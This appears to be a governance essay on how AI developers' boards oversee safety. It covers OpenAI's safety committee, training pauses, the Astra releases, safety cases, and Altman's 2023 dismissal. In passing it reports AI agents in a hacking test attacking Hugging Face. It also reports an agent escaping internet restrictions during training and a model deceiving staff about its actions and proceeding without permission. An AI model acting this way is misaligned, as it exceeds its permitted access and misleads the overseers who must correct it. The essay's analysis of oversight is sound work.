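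When OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee in May 2024, the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. That September, when Altman left the committee, the company gave it and the full board authority to delay a release until management had dealt with safety concerns. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) also said that the committee would approve a new framework with defined criteria for launches, receive briefings from company leaders on safety tests, and have regular contact with safety staff.

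The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement added several protections:

- The company and the nonprofit must put the committee's "effective approval right" into a contract and send the attorney general a copy.
- The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general notice before it makes a material change to the committee's authority.

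Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar promise of advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

An approval right is stronger than a veto or a power to delay because a release must wait until the committee agrees. With a veto, the release goes ahead unless directors act in time, so busy or uncertain directors let it through by doing nothing. But the agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If management's practice was to brief the committee and release the model unless someone objected, the new right may be no more than the old power to delay. The contract would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

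### Whether the rules cover training and internal use

Control over releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The agreement with California is ambiguous about the committee's power over training and testing. It lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", but does not mention halting a training run or a test. However, the committee also has the right to approve safety practices in "model development and deployment". Restarting a hacking test after the agents had crashed a server seems to be part of model development, so the committee would have had grounds to claim authority over the July 7 decision. It could have done so only if someone had told it about the decision beforehand.

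The chair's right to attend company board meetings would not have been enough either. If management told neither board about the crash, the chair would have heard nothing about it at those meetings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers more than releases. It applies to models that only staff use, and it requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the critical level, whatever the company plans to do with the model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version because it applies largely to models that outsiders use and omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level.

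OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the narrower document but not if it breaks the broader one, even though the broader one covers the activities that went wrong in 2026. A committee that wants to protect the broader promises could write them into its contract with the company, so that management could not drop them on its own.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safety reviews at every stage, from research through internal use to public release. It says that the Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions and that the committee may oversee them. The word "may" means that someone, probably a manager, chooses which decisions go to the directors.

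### Who made the decisions of August and September 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was slowing development in response to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had also blocked models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed individual tasks before letting them resume.

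These measures took OpenAI time and money, so the pause was more than symbolic. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. No public account seems to establish whether Altman, the board or the committee ordered the pause, or whether directors approved the restart of the largest run on August 28.

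#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the company's evidence that the safeguards were adequate. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never targeted systems outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time.

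A director with no technical training could have asked what would stop the other 8.5% of forbidden requests, or whether Astra had recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI describes further layers of monitoring that are relevant to the first question. But its announcement does not mention the board or the committee, even though the committee exists for this kind of release.

Management was also applying a standard that it had not finished writing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had intended to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the critical level, because the 2025 version did not specify which safeguards such a model would need. Instead, the company chose Astra's safeguards as it went along. They may have been good, but the committee had no previously agreed list to compare them with.

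#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI paused training again, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model it had planned to release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission.

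Altman told CNBC that shelving the model was normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, the decision served both OpenAI's commercial interest and the public's, so the directors did not have to choose between them. Encouragingly, the case shows that concerns from OpenAI's researchers could stop a release, but it reveals little about what would happen if a profitable model were dangerous. Again, public sources do not establish what the committee did.

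The chief executive may not have made some of the most important decisions. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article carried by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they thought nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved.

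A board can still hold Altman responsible for how he delegates, but directors would have to ask different questions, such as whether he knew staff had objected and whether his deputies could put a release date ahead of monitoring without telling him.

### Has any board overruled its chief executive on safety?

No board at the five developers is publicly known to have overruled its chief executive on a safety decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, largely because they did not trust what he told them, but they did not reverse any decision to release or train a model.

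Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had held up other models while management gathered more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, welcomes this but notes that the reasons for the delays are not public.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that management listens to the committee. It does not establish that Altman wanted to release either model on the original date, or that he would have accepted a delay that lost OpenAI its lead over a competitor. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely, but the nonprofit's committee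 is supposed to be able to stop the company.

The lack of a public case is hard to interpret. A chief executive who expects the board to refuse a release may withdraw it first, and boards rarely publicise their disagreements. Directors who approved everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by disclosing how many releases, training runs and restarts the committee reviewed each year, and how many it delayed. Not For Private Gain has asked for such an account in the company's first annual report on its mission.

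### Procedures that help non-specialists decide

Directors who cannot judge a model themselves can still insist on a procedure that exposes weak arguments. The following procedures can help, although management can get around each of them.

#### Thresholds fixed in advance

Thresholds help directors follow technical judgements. For example, one of OpenAI's tests for the critical level is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Specialists have to run the tests, but any director can ask whether the model reached the threshold and what the rules require if it did.

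Management can get around a risk threshold by rewriting it when a model gets close. In 2023 OpenAI's policy was not to release any model rated above medium risk. Under its April 2025 rules, it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Although OpenAI might argue that holding back does little good once an equally dangerous model is available, such a rule lets the least careful competitor lower the standard for everyone. Two companies with the same rule could each use the other's release to justify their next one.

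Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. The company was also deciding what to do with Astra at the time. The new rules may well be stricter, but a board should still separate the two decisions. It could do this by applying any looser rule only to models whose testing has not yet begun. The directors have a basis for insisting on this because the company promised in 2024 that the committee would approve its framework.

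Management can weaken a vaguely worded rule without rewriting it. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a dangerous model, and management decides what is sufficient. The board's safety committee can set a higher standard because the attorneys general's terms let it halt a release that the thresholds would allow.

#### A safety case that management must defend

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, management might claim that no agent in a planned hacking test can harm another company. It would then have to show that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice if one does, and that someone will stop the test in time. It would list evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempts to break out of the test environment.

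Directors can examine a safety case without being able to build one. They can ask which claim has the weakest support and what would happen if it were false. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitors designed to read its agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A safety case for restarting on July 7 would have had no evidence for its claim about monitoring, and a director could have noticed that.

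On September 28, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

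Several senior managers would review each case, including the head of research for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Mowshowitz would like the board and technical staff to have a veto too, so that the power is not concentrated at one level of management.

Extra vetoes help most when the people who hold them have different information. Suppose, for illustration, that any of three managers can veto a training run, and that each would spot half of all unsafe runs. If they judge independently, at least one will object to 87.5% of unsafe runs. If they all read the same report, and it omits the problem half the time, they will miss the same runs and catch only 50%. Extra vetoes also block more safe runs. If each manager wrongly blocks 10% of safe runs, three managers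 judging independently will block about 27%.

A safety case can also fail because it covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew in Afghanistan. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. Directors should be wary of a safety case that has never led anyone to change a plan.

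#### A written dissent from the safety team

The head of safety could write a page giving the best argument against each major release or restart and send it directly to the committee. If the safety team supports the release, it can explain how its judgment would most likely turn out to be wrong. Directors then see a disagreement between two informed sides, which is easier to judge than a single confident recommendation. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar exercise, in which staff imagine that a training run has gone badly and explain why.

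*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2023 rules, recommends going further and letting several groups block a risky decision. It gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had advised against the launch but could not veto it. Dissent is also of little use if it does not reach the people who decide. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers' company had first recommended in writing against launching in such cold weather.

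Managers can weaken a dissent by pressuring its author. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, who also has research responsibilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The chief research officer said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. That may happen, but Jain would also be arguing against a training run to a boss who may share responsibility for it. The committee should receive her first draft and find out privately whether anyone asked her to change it.

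#### An independent reviewer

Someone outside management can tell directors whether the evidence supports the safety case, but management can defeat the review by asking the reviewer an easy question. An evaluator asked to test whether a model refuses harmful requests may do it well and never learn that the monitors were switched off.

Restrictions on what a reviewer may report can also weaken a finding. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now working inside OpenAI, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, as Mowshowitz explains. This is a reasonable compromise for a public report, but in a confidential report to directors, the reviewer should be free to include unconfirmed accounts and label them as unconfirmed.

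#### Conditions for restarting

Stopping is often easier than deciding when it is safe to start again. After a failure, a board can require management to meet a short list of conditions:

1. Staff know what caused the failure, or can show that the new safeguards work whatever the cause.
2. Someone other than the engineers who made the repair has tried to get past it.
3. The monitors are running, and a named person can stop the activity at any hour.
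4. A named executive has signed the restart, and the committee has approved it if anyone outside the company was at risk.

OpenAI followed part of this approach with a model that it trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused staff access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

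In October 2026, US government agencies published voluntary practices that include similar technical checks. The agencies advise developers to confirm that monitors, activity records, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They leave the decision to restart to senior leadership, which should go ahead only if it is satisfied with the risk. A board can adopt these checks and also require its own approval.

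Management can get around a rule that requires approval to restart paused training by resuming in stages too small to need approval, or by calling the next run a new project. It can also narrow what the monitors cover. It has a continuing incentive to do so, because monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

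A rule can also fail because nobody follows it under pressure. In August, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If the rule applied to the training run from which an agent escaped on September 20, and California is right that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape, staff broke the rule. Directors can check this by comparing the times of the alert and the shutdown. They can also require software to stop the run automatically when the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend automatic stops for urgent alerts that nobody acknowledges in time.

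## Readiness to dismiss and replace the chief executive

If a chief executive repeatedly evades the board's rules on releases and restarts, the directors may have to replace them. In most companies the directors can do this by an ordinary vote, but staff, investors and business partners can make the decision impossible to sustain. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and four days later it agreed to take him back.

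### From confidence to dismissal

Karnofsky quotes Reid Hoffman, a former member of OpenAI's board, explaining a traffic-light scheme for how directors view the chief executive. At green, the directors only advise the chief executive, though they may want to discuss something as large as a sale of the company before it goes ahead, and a discussion that goes badly can end the green state. At yellow, they have doubts. At red, they know they need someone new, but the current chief executive may stay in office for a while and may not have been told.

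Hoffman thinks inexperienced boards go wrong by staying at yellow indefinitely, without agreeing on an end date or on what would move them to green or red. Staff who sense the doubt may then put off difficult decisions. Safety oversight can also suffer, because a chief executive who feels under suspicion has a reason to tell the board less, and has months in which to win over staff and wavering directors.

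Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI director who told Altman of his dismissal, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). No public account suggests that the board agreed during that year on what Altman would have to do to regain its confidence.

How long yellow should last depends on how quickly the directors can tell whether the chief executive is careful. In the earlier example, a careless leader skipped the required review in 30% of releases and a careful one in 2%. Directors who began 50% sure that their chief executive was careful would need to see seven reviewed releases in a row to be 90% sure. With three or four major releases a year, this would take about two years. If auditors also counted minor releases, for a total of ten a month, it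 would take about three weeks.

However, almost anyone can follow the rules for three weeks when they know the board is watching. The directors would learn more by auditing releases made before they declared yellow. A quick audit takes six to eight weeks, which seems a reasonable limit on how long yellow can last.

### What a board needs before it votes

A failed dismissal can leave a board worse off than if it had done nothing, because the chief executive returns stronger and the directors who objected usually leave. If failure would do as much damage as success would do good, the directors should go ahead only if they think the chance of success is above 50%. If failure would do three times as much damage, the threshold rises to 75%. Directors have to take most of the steps that raise the chance of success before the vote.

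The directors first need a record that would persuade people outside the board. It should give the date of each incident, the evidence, and the chief executive's answer where the board could ask for one without causing a cover-up. Two executives brought OpenAI's directors serious allegations in October 2023, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages but sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Evidence in that form may convince the directors who read it, but they cannot easily show it to anyone else.

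Directors also need their own lawyer. A company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, but they take daily instructions from its executives and may not see the board's side of a dispute. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said a company lawyer tried to intimidate her afterward, as Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. By her account, the lawyer argued that the directors would breach their duties if they stayed on and the company fell apart. She disagreed, because the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. A lawyer working only for the board could have prepared the directors for this argument. That lawyer could also check whether the vote is valid, what severance the chief executive can claim, and how much the board can say publicly without risking a defamation suit.

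When a board dismisses a chief executive, someone must be ready to take over that day. The interim chief executive should know and accept the reasons for the dismissal, since a person who knows only some of them may turn against the board when colleagues protest. The board also needs a second candidate in case the first withdraws.

Directors can openly prepare for much of the work of replacing a chief executive by writing an emergency succession plan, which every company needs in case its chief executive falls ill or dies. The plan names an interim chief executive and settles who can approve payments, who controls the computing accounts and AI model files, and who calls the main partners. An AI developer could add a rule that no one starts or restarts a risky training run during the handover. If the board updates the plan every year, another update does not suggest that it distrusts the chief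 executive.

Finally, the board should draft its explanations for the dismissal in advance. Employees will want to know what the chief executive did and whether their jobs and shares are safe. Investors will ask who is in charge and what the plan is, and a partner that supplies computing power will ask whether its contracts still stand. If the directors don't answer these questions within a day, the dismissed chief executive's friends will answer them instead.

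### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board that autumn had three members who worked for the company (Altman, Sutskever and the chair, Greg Brockman) and three outside directors (Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the outside directors had talked in secret for weeks about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, according to Farrow and Marantz (2026) in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker article. On Thursday, November 16, the four voted to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting.

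At noon on Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The board also removed Brockman, who was not on the call, as chair but wanted him to remain president. Brockman resigned that evening, according to Fortune (2023). The only reason the board gave in its public announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

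On Saturday, staff received an internal message attributing the dismissal to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, as MacLellan (2023) reports in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. According to the message, the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. This ruled out most of the reasons that might have led employees to accept his removal. Investors pressed for his return, and the directors began to negotiate. Altman had set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and was on the phone for more than 12 hours a day.

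The talks failed on Sunday. Murati wanted Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports that Shear wrote that he had asked why the board removed Altman before he accepted the job, and that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety. News reports at the time suggested that the directors had also approached Dario Amodei about leading a merged OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he declined. Late on Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

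By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all of them. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

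After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors could still outvote him, because Altman and Brockman had already left the board. The three had the legal right to keep Altman out, but hardly anyone would have stayed to work for his replacement.

The employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would have made many of them rich, and the dismissal put it in doubt. Signing was also easy, because the letter threatened resignation without committing anyone to it, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk. Fewer people would probably have left than signed. The directors could not know how many fewer, and losing even a third of the research staff might have crippled the company.

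Late on November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. But the departing directors won two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an independent investigation.

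### What later inquiries added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board. According to the summary, the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but "his conduct did not mandate removal". His dismissal had resulted from a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, as Fortune (2024) reports. OpenAI also said that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond.

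Whether conduct mandates removal is an odd test for a chief executive, because very little short of a crime leaves a board with no choice. OpenAI's directors had to decide whether they could still oversee Altman. In SRF's Swiss radio interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner explains that they could not do their job without trusting him.

Farrow and Marantz's reporting in 2026 cast doubt on how thorough the investigation had been. They found that it concentrated on possible crimes, and that directors received oral briefings instead of a written report. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Some directors told the magazine that another investigation might be necessary. Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages, regards Altman as untrustworthy and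 calls the investigation mostly fake. His judgment is harsher than the evidence he quotes supports, but directors who rely on an oral briefing cannot check it later or pass it on to their successors.

Farrow and Marantz also report that when Altman became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to. Brockman called this altruistic, but the directors were alarmed when they found out, because Altman had in effect chosen two people to judge him in the board's place. The board voted to remove Altman in 2023, but neither that vote nor his promise kept him from returning to the job.

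At the trial in spring 2026, former directors testified that they had removed Altman for "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. Murati confirmed some of the complaints about him. The board therefore had more support for its decision than employees could have guessed from its one-sentence explanation in November 2023.

The testimony also showed that the directors had built part of their case on the account of one executive, Murati, without making sure that she would support dismissing the chief executive. In an earlier deposition for the same lawsuit, Sutskever said that much of his evidence came from Murati and that he had not checked it with others involved. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

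### The case for bringing Altman back

Khaleej Times reports that Murati, who criticized Altman but wanted him to stay, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". An executive can think, without contradiction, that a leader is sometimes deceptive and that removing him in this way would do more harm.

Her side also had a safety argument. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work for an ordinary company, with no nonprofit board above them, and the directors would have controlled an organisation with few staff left. In their letter, employees made the more personal complaint that the directors had shown they were not competent to oversee OpenAI.

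Altman played down his part in November 2026, attributing the employees' support to having gathered people motivated by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Many of them surely did believe in the mission, and some may have thought Altman was the person most likely to achieve it. But the share sale gave them the same reason to sign whether or not they believed in it, so it is impossible to tell from the letter whether the mission or the sale mattered more.

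### Why the dismissal did not last

Most governance experts who commented at the time blamed the board's preparation. Those MacLellan interviewed criticised the board for leaving out its own chair, surprising investors, and announcing the decision on a Friday afternoon, when employees had no chance to discuss it with anyone. They also thought the board was too small and inexperienced. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said the directors may have made the right decision but undermined it by how they carried it out.

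Toner has defended the secrecy, saying the board acted abruptly to keep Altman from organising opposition, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*. That fear was reasonable, considering what he organised in four days. It is a good reason for not consulting Brockman, and perhaps Microsoft. But it does not explain why the directors had no second successor ready, or why they still had no fuller statement on Sunday, since four people and a lawyer could have prepared both in complete secrecy.

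A fuller statement might have exposed the executives who had complained, and Altman could have disputed it in court. The directors could have reduced these risks by asking the executives beforehand what they would confirm, or by describing incidents that the board itself had witnessed. If the executives had refused to confirm anything, the board would have learned before the vote that it could not count on them.

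*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a different explanation, which depends less on the directors' mistakes. The chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social purpose. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to raise profits by making it less responsible. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for the harm and sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the company's costly commitments before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

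The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did by putting a nonprofit in control. The Harvard chapter argues that this protects against the wrong people, because the strongest pressure for profit at an AI developer comes from "superstakeholders", people and companies that the developer cannot do without and that also hold a large stake in its future profits. At OpenAI in 2023, these were Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power, and employees with shares. Neither had a vote on the board, but together they reversed its decision to dismiss the chief executive. The chapter predicts that the same pressure will push Anthropic towards maximising profit.

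This explanation fits the events well, but one case cannot establish how often the same thing will happen. Preparation could also still matter. Employees who stand to gain from a share sale do not all care equally about the money, and a documented account of how Altman had misled the board might have kept some of them from signing. With a few hundred fewer signatures, Microsoft's offer would have looked less like a rescue and more like an attempt to poach staff.

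If the board had lacked good grounds for dismissing Altman, its decision should not have stood, however well it had prepared. In 2023 it seemed quite possible that the board had no good grounds, because nobody outside it knew of any. That is harder to believe after the 2026 testimony. The grounds were serious because the board's work depended on what Altman told it. But a pattern of small deceptions doesn't make a chief executive's position impossible overnight, as theft would, so a board that acts on one has to show people the pattern.

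Others think no board could have succeeded within that structure. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the nonprofit's control as a firewall that could not withstand money. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that such self-governance is not enough without regulation, as Channel Futures reports. Toner still defends her vote. When The Verge asked her in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, and called for structures that involve more people.

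Founders have lost their jobs at other valuable technology companies. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017, when several of its largest investors demanded it after a series of scandals. At OpenAI, investors wanted the directors to reinstate Sam Altman after dismissing him. A dismissal over safety is likely to resemble OpenAI's case more than Uber's, because a chief executive who takes too many risks with AI models may be making investors a great deal of money.

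OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and on its employees probably made it possible to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal, and the board's silence explains why the reversal took only four days. A better-prepared board might still have lost, but directors can fix poor preparation without anyone else's agreement, unlike the company's dependence on others.

### How rarely boards dismiss chief executives

Even boards without such a handicap seldom dismiss a chief executive. Luke Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) tries to explain why large American companies force out only about 2% of their chief executives a year. In Taylor's model, a board gradually learns a chief executive's ability from the company's profits, and makes a change when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost. The model reproduces the low rate of dismissals only if the average board behaves as if a change would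 cost shareholders at least $200 million.

Taylor estimates that most of this reflects entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders. Entrenchment here means that directors find dismissal personally unpleasant or risky, or feel loyal to the chief executive. In the model, shareholder value would rise by about 3% if boards ignored these feelings. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, and they concern profits. Directors could well be more reluctant to dismiss a chief executive over safety, because they would have to accept an obvious loss now to reduce the chance of a disaster that may never happen.

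The 2% may also be too low, because companies often present a dismissal as a retirement. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, 2021) avoids having to classify each departure as voluntary or forced. It estimates that between 38% and 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Boards therefore discipline chief executives more often than the official dismissals suggest, and do much of it without saying so publicly. The paper also finds that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability.

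Boards also dismiss chief executives for poor results that one person can hardly control. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry was doing badly. By the same logic, an AI developer's chief executive may be least likely to be dismissed during a boom, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest and the board has the least financial reason to look closely.

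A quiet, negotiated departure might suit a safety dispute better than a sudden dismissal, because it gives staff time to adjust and avoids a public fight. But it works only if the chief executive agrees to go, and the board would have to take release decisions away from the chief executive in the meantime. The successor may also not learn the reason for the departure and may then repeat the mistake.

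### Succession plans at AI developers

Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as chief executive and director on November 12, 2026, with immediate effect, after leading the company for 33 years. The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company, 中国企业家杂志 reports. It also announced a new chair, Harvey Jones, according to the summary in Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. The announcement gave no reason for Huang's departure. Because he resigned, employees had no board decision to overturn, so the case tests an emergency plan but not a contested dismissal.

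None of the leading AI developers appears to have said publicly who would take over in an emergency. Companies have good reasons to keep names private, since a named successor can become a rival to the chief executive and candidates who were passed over may leave. They could still disclose that a plan exists, how often directors review it, and whether it covers dismissal as well as illness. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have succession guidelines that cover emergencies. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta are listed and where Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, has no equivalent rule.

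Some of the obvious deputies would not suit a board that had just dismissed the chief executive. OpenAI's president is still Brockman, who resigned in protest when the board last dismissed its chief executive. Anthropic's president is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Either might serve well if the chief executive fell ill, but the board could not assume that they would help to carry out a dismissal. Alphabet is better placed, because Demis Hassabis already runs its AI laboratory and Pichai has no controlling stake that he could use to resist removal. At Meta and SpaceX, a plan for replacing the chief executive against his will would be of little use, because he controls the shareholder vote.

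OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors therefore need a separate plan for replacing a chief executive they dismiss. A director or senior outsider could agree in advance to serve for a few months, with the company's most respected researchers ready to run the technical work. During its yearly emergency planning, the board should ask those researchers in general terms whether they would stay under an interim leader. It could also arrange for employees' planned share sales to go ahead whoever is chief executive, so that nobody has to choose between supporting the board's decision and protecting their savings. A buyer could still withdraw, as Thrive might have done in 2023, but employees would know that the board was not putting their money at risk.

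## How directors themselves are held to account

Directors seldom face legal consequences for being slow to dismiss a reckless chief executive, or for never discovering the recklessness. The business judgment rule protects directors whose informed decisions turn out badly. Delaware law also imposes a duty of oversight, so the rule doesn't protect directors who never tried to find out what was going on. Directors must set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and act on its warnings.

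### From Caremark to Blue Bell

The duty comes from a 1996 judgment about Caremark International, a healthcare company whose shareholders blamed its directors for weak controls that had let employees break the law. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies are run, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. According to the lawyers Mentzel and Barney, this includes having a reporting system designed to routinely get the right information to the board in time.

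Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it or its warnings ("red flags"). In both cases shareholders must prove bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Shareholders must also win the right to pursue the claim before they can prove anything. The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to it, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they describe specific facts suggesting that the board cannot judge it fairly, for example because most of its members would probably be liable.

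The best-known claim to clear this obstacle is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three customers died in a listeria outbreak in early 2015, after which Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

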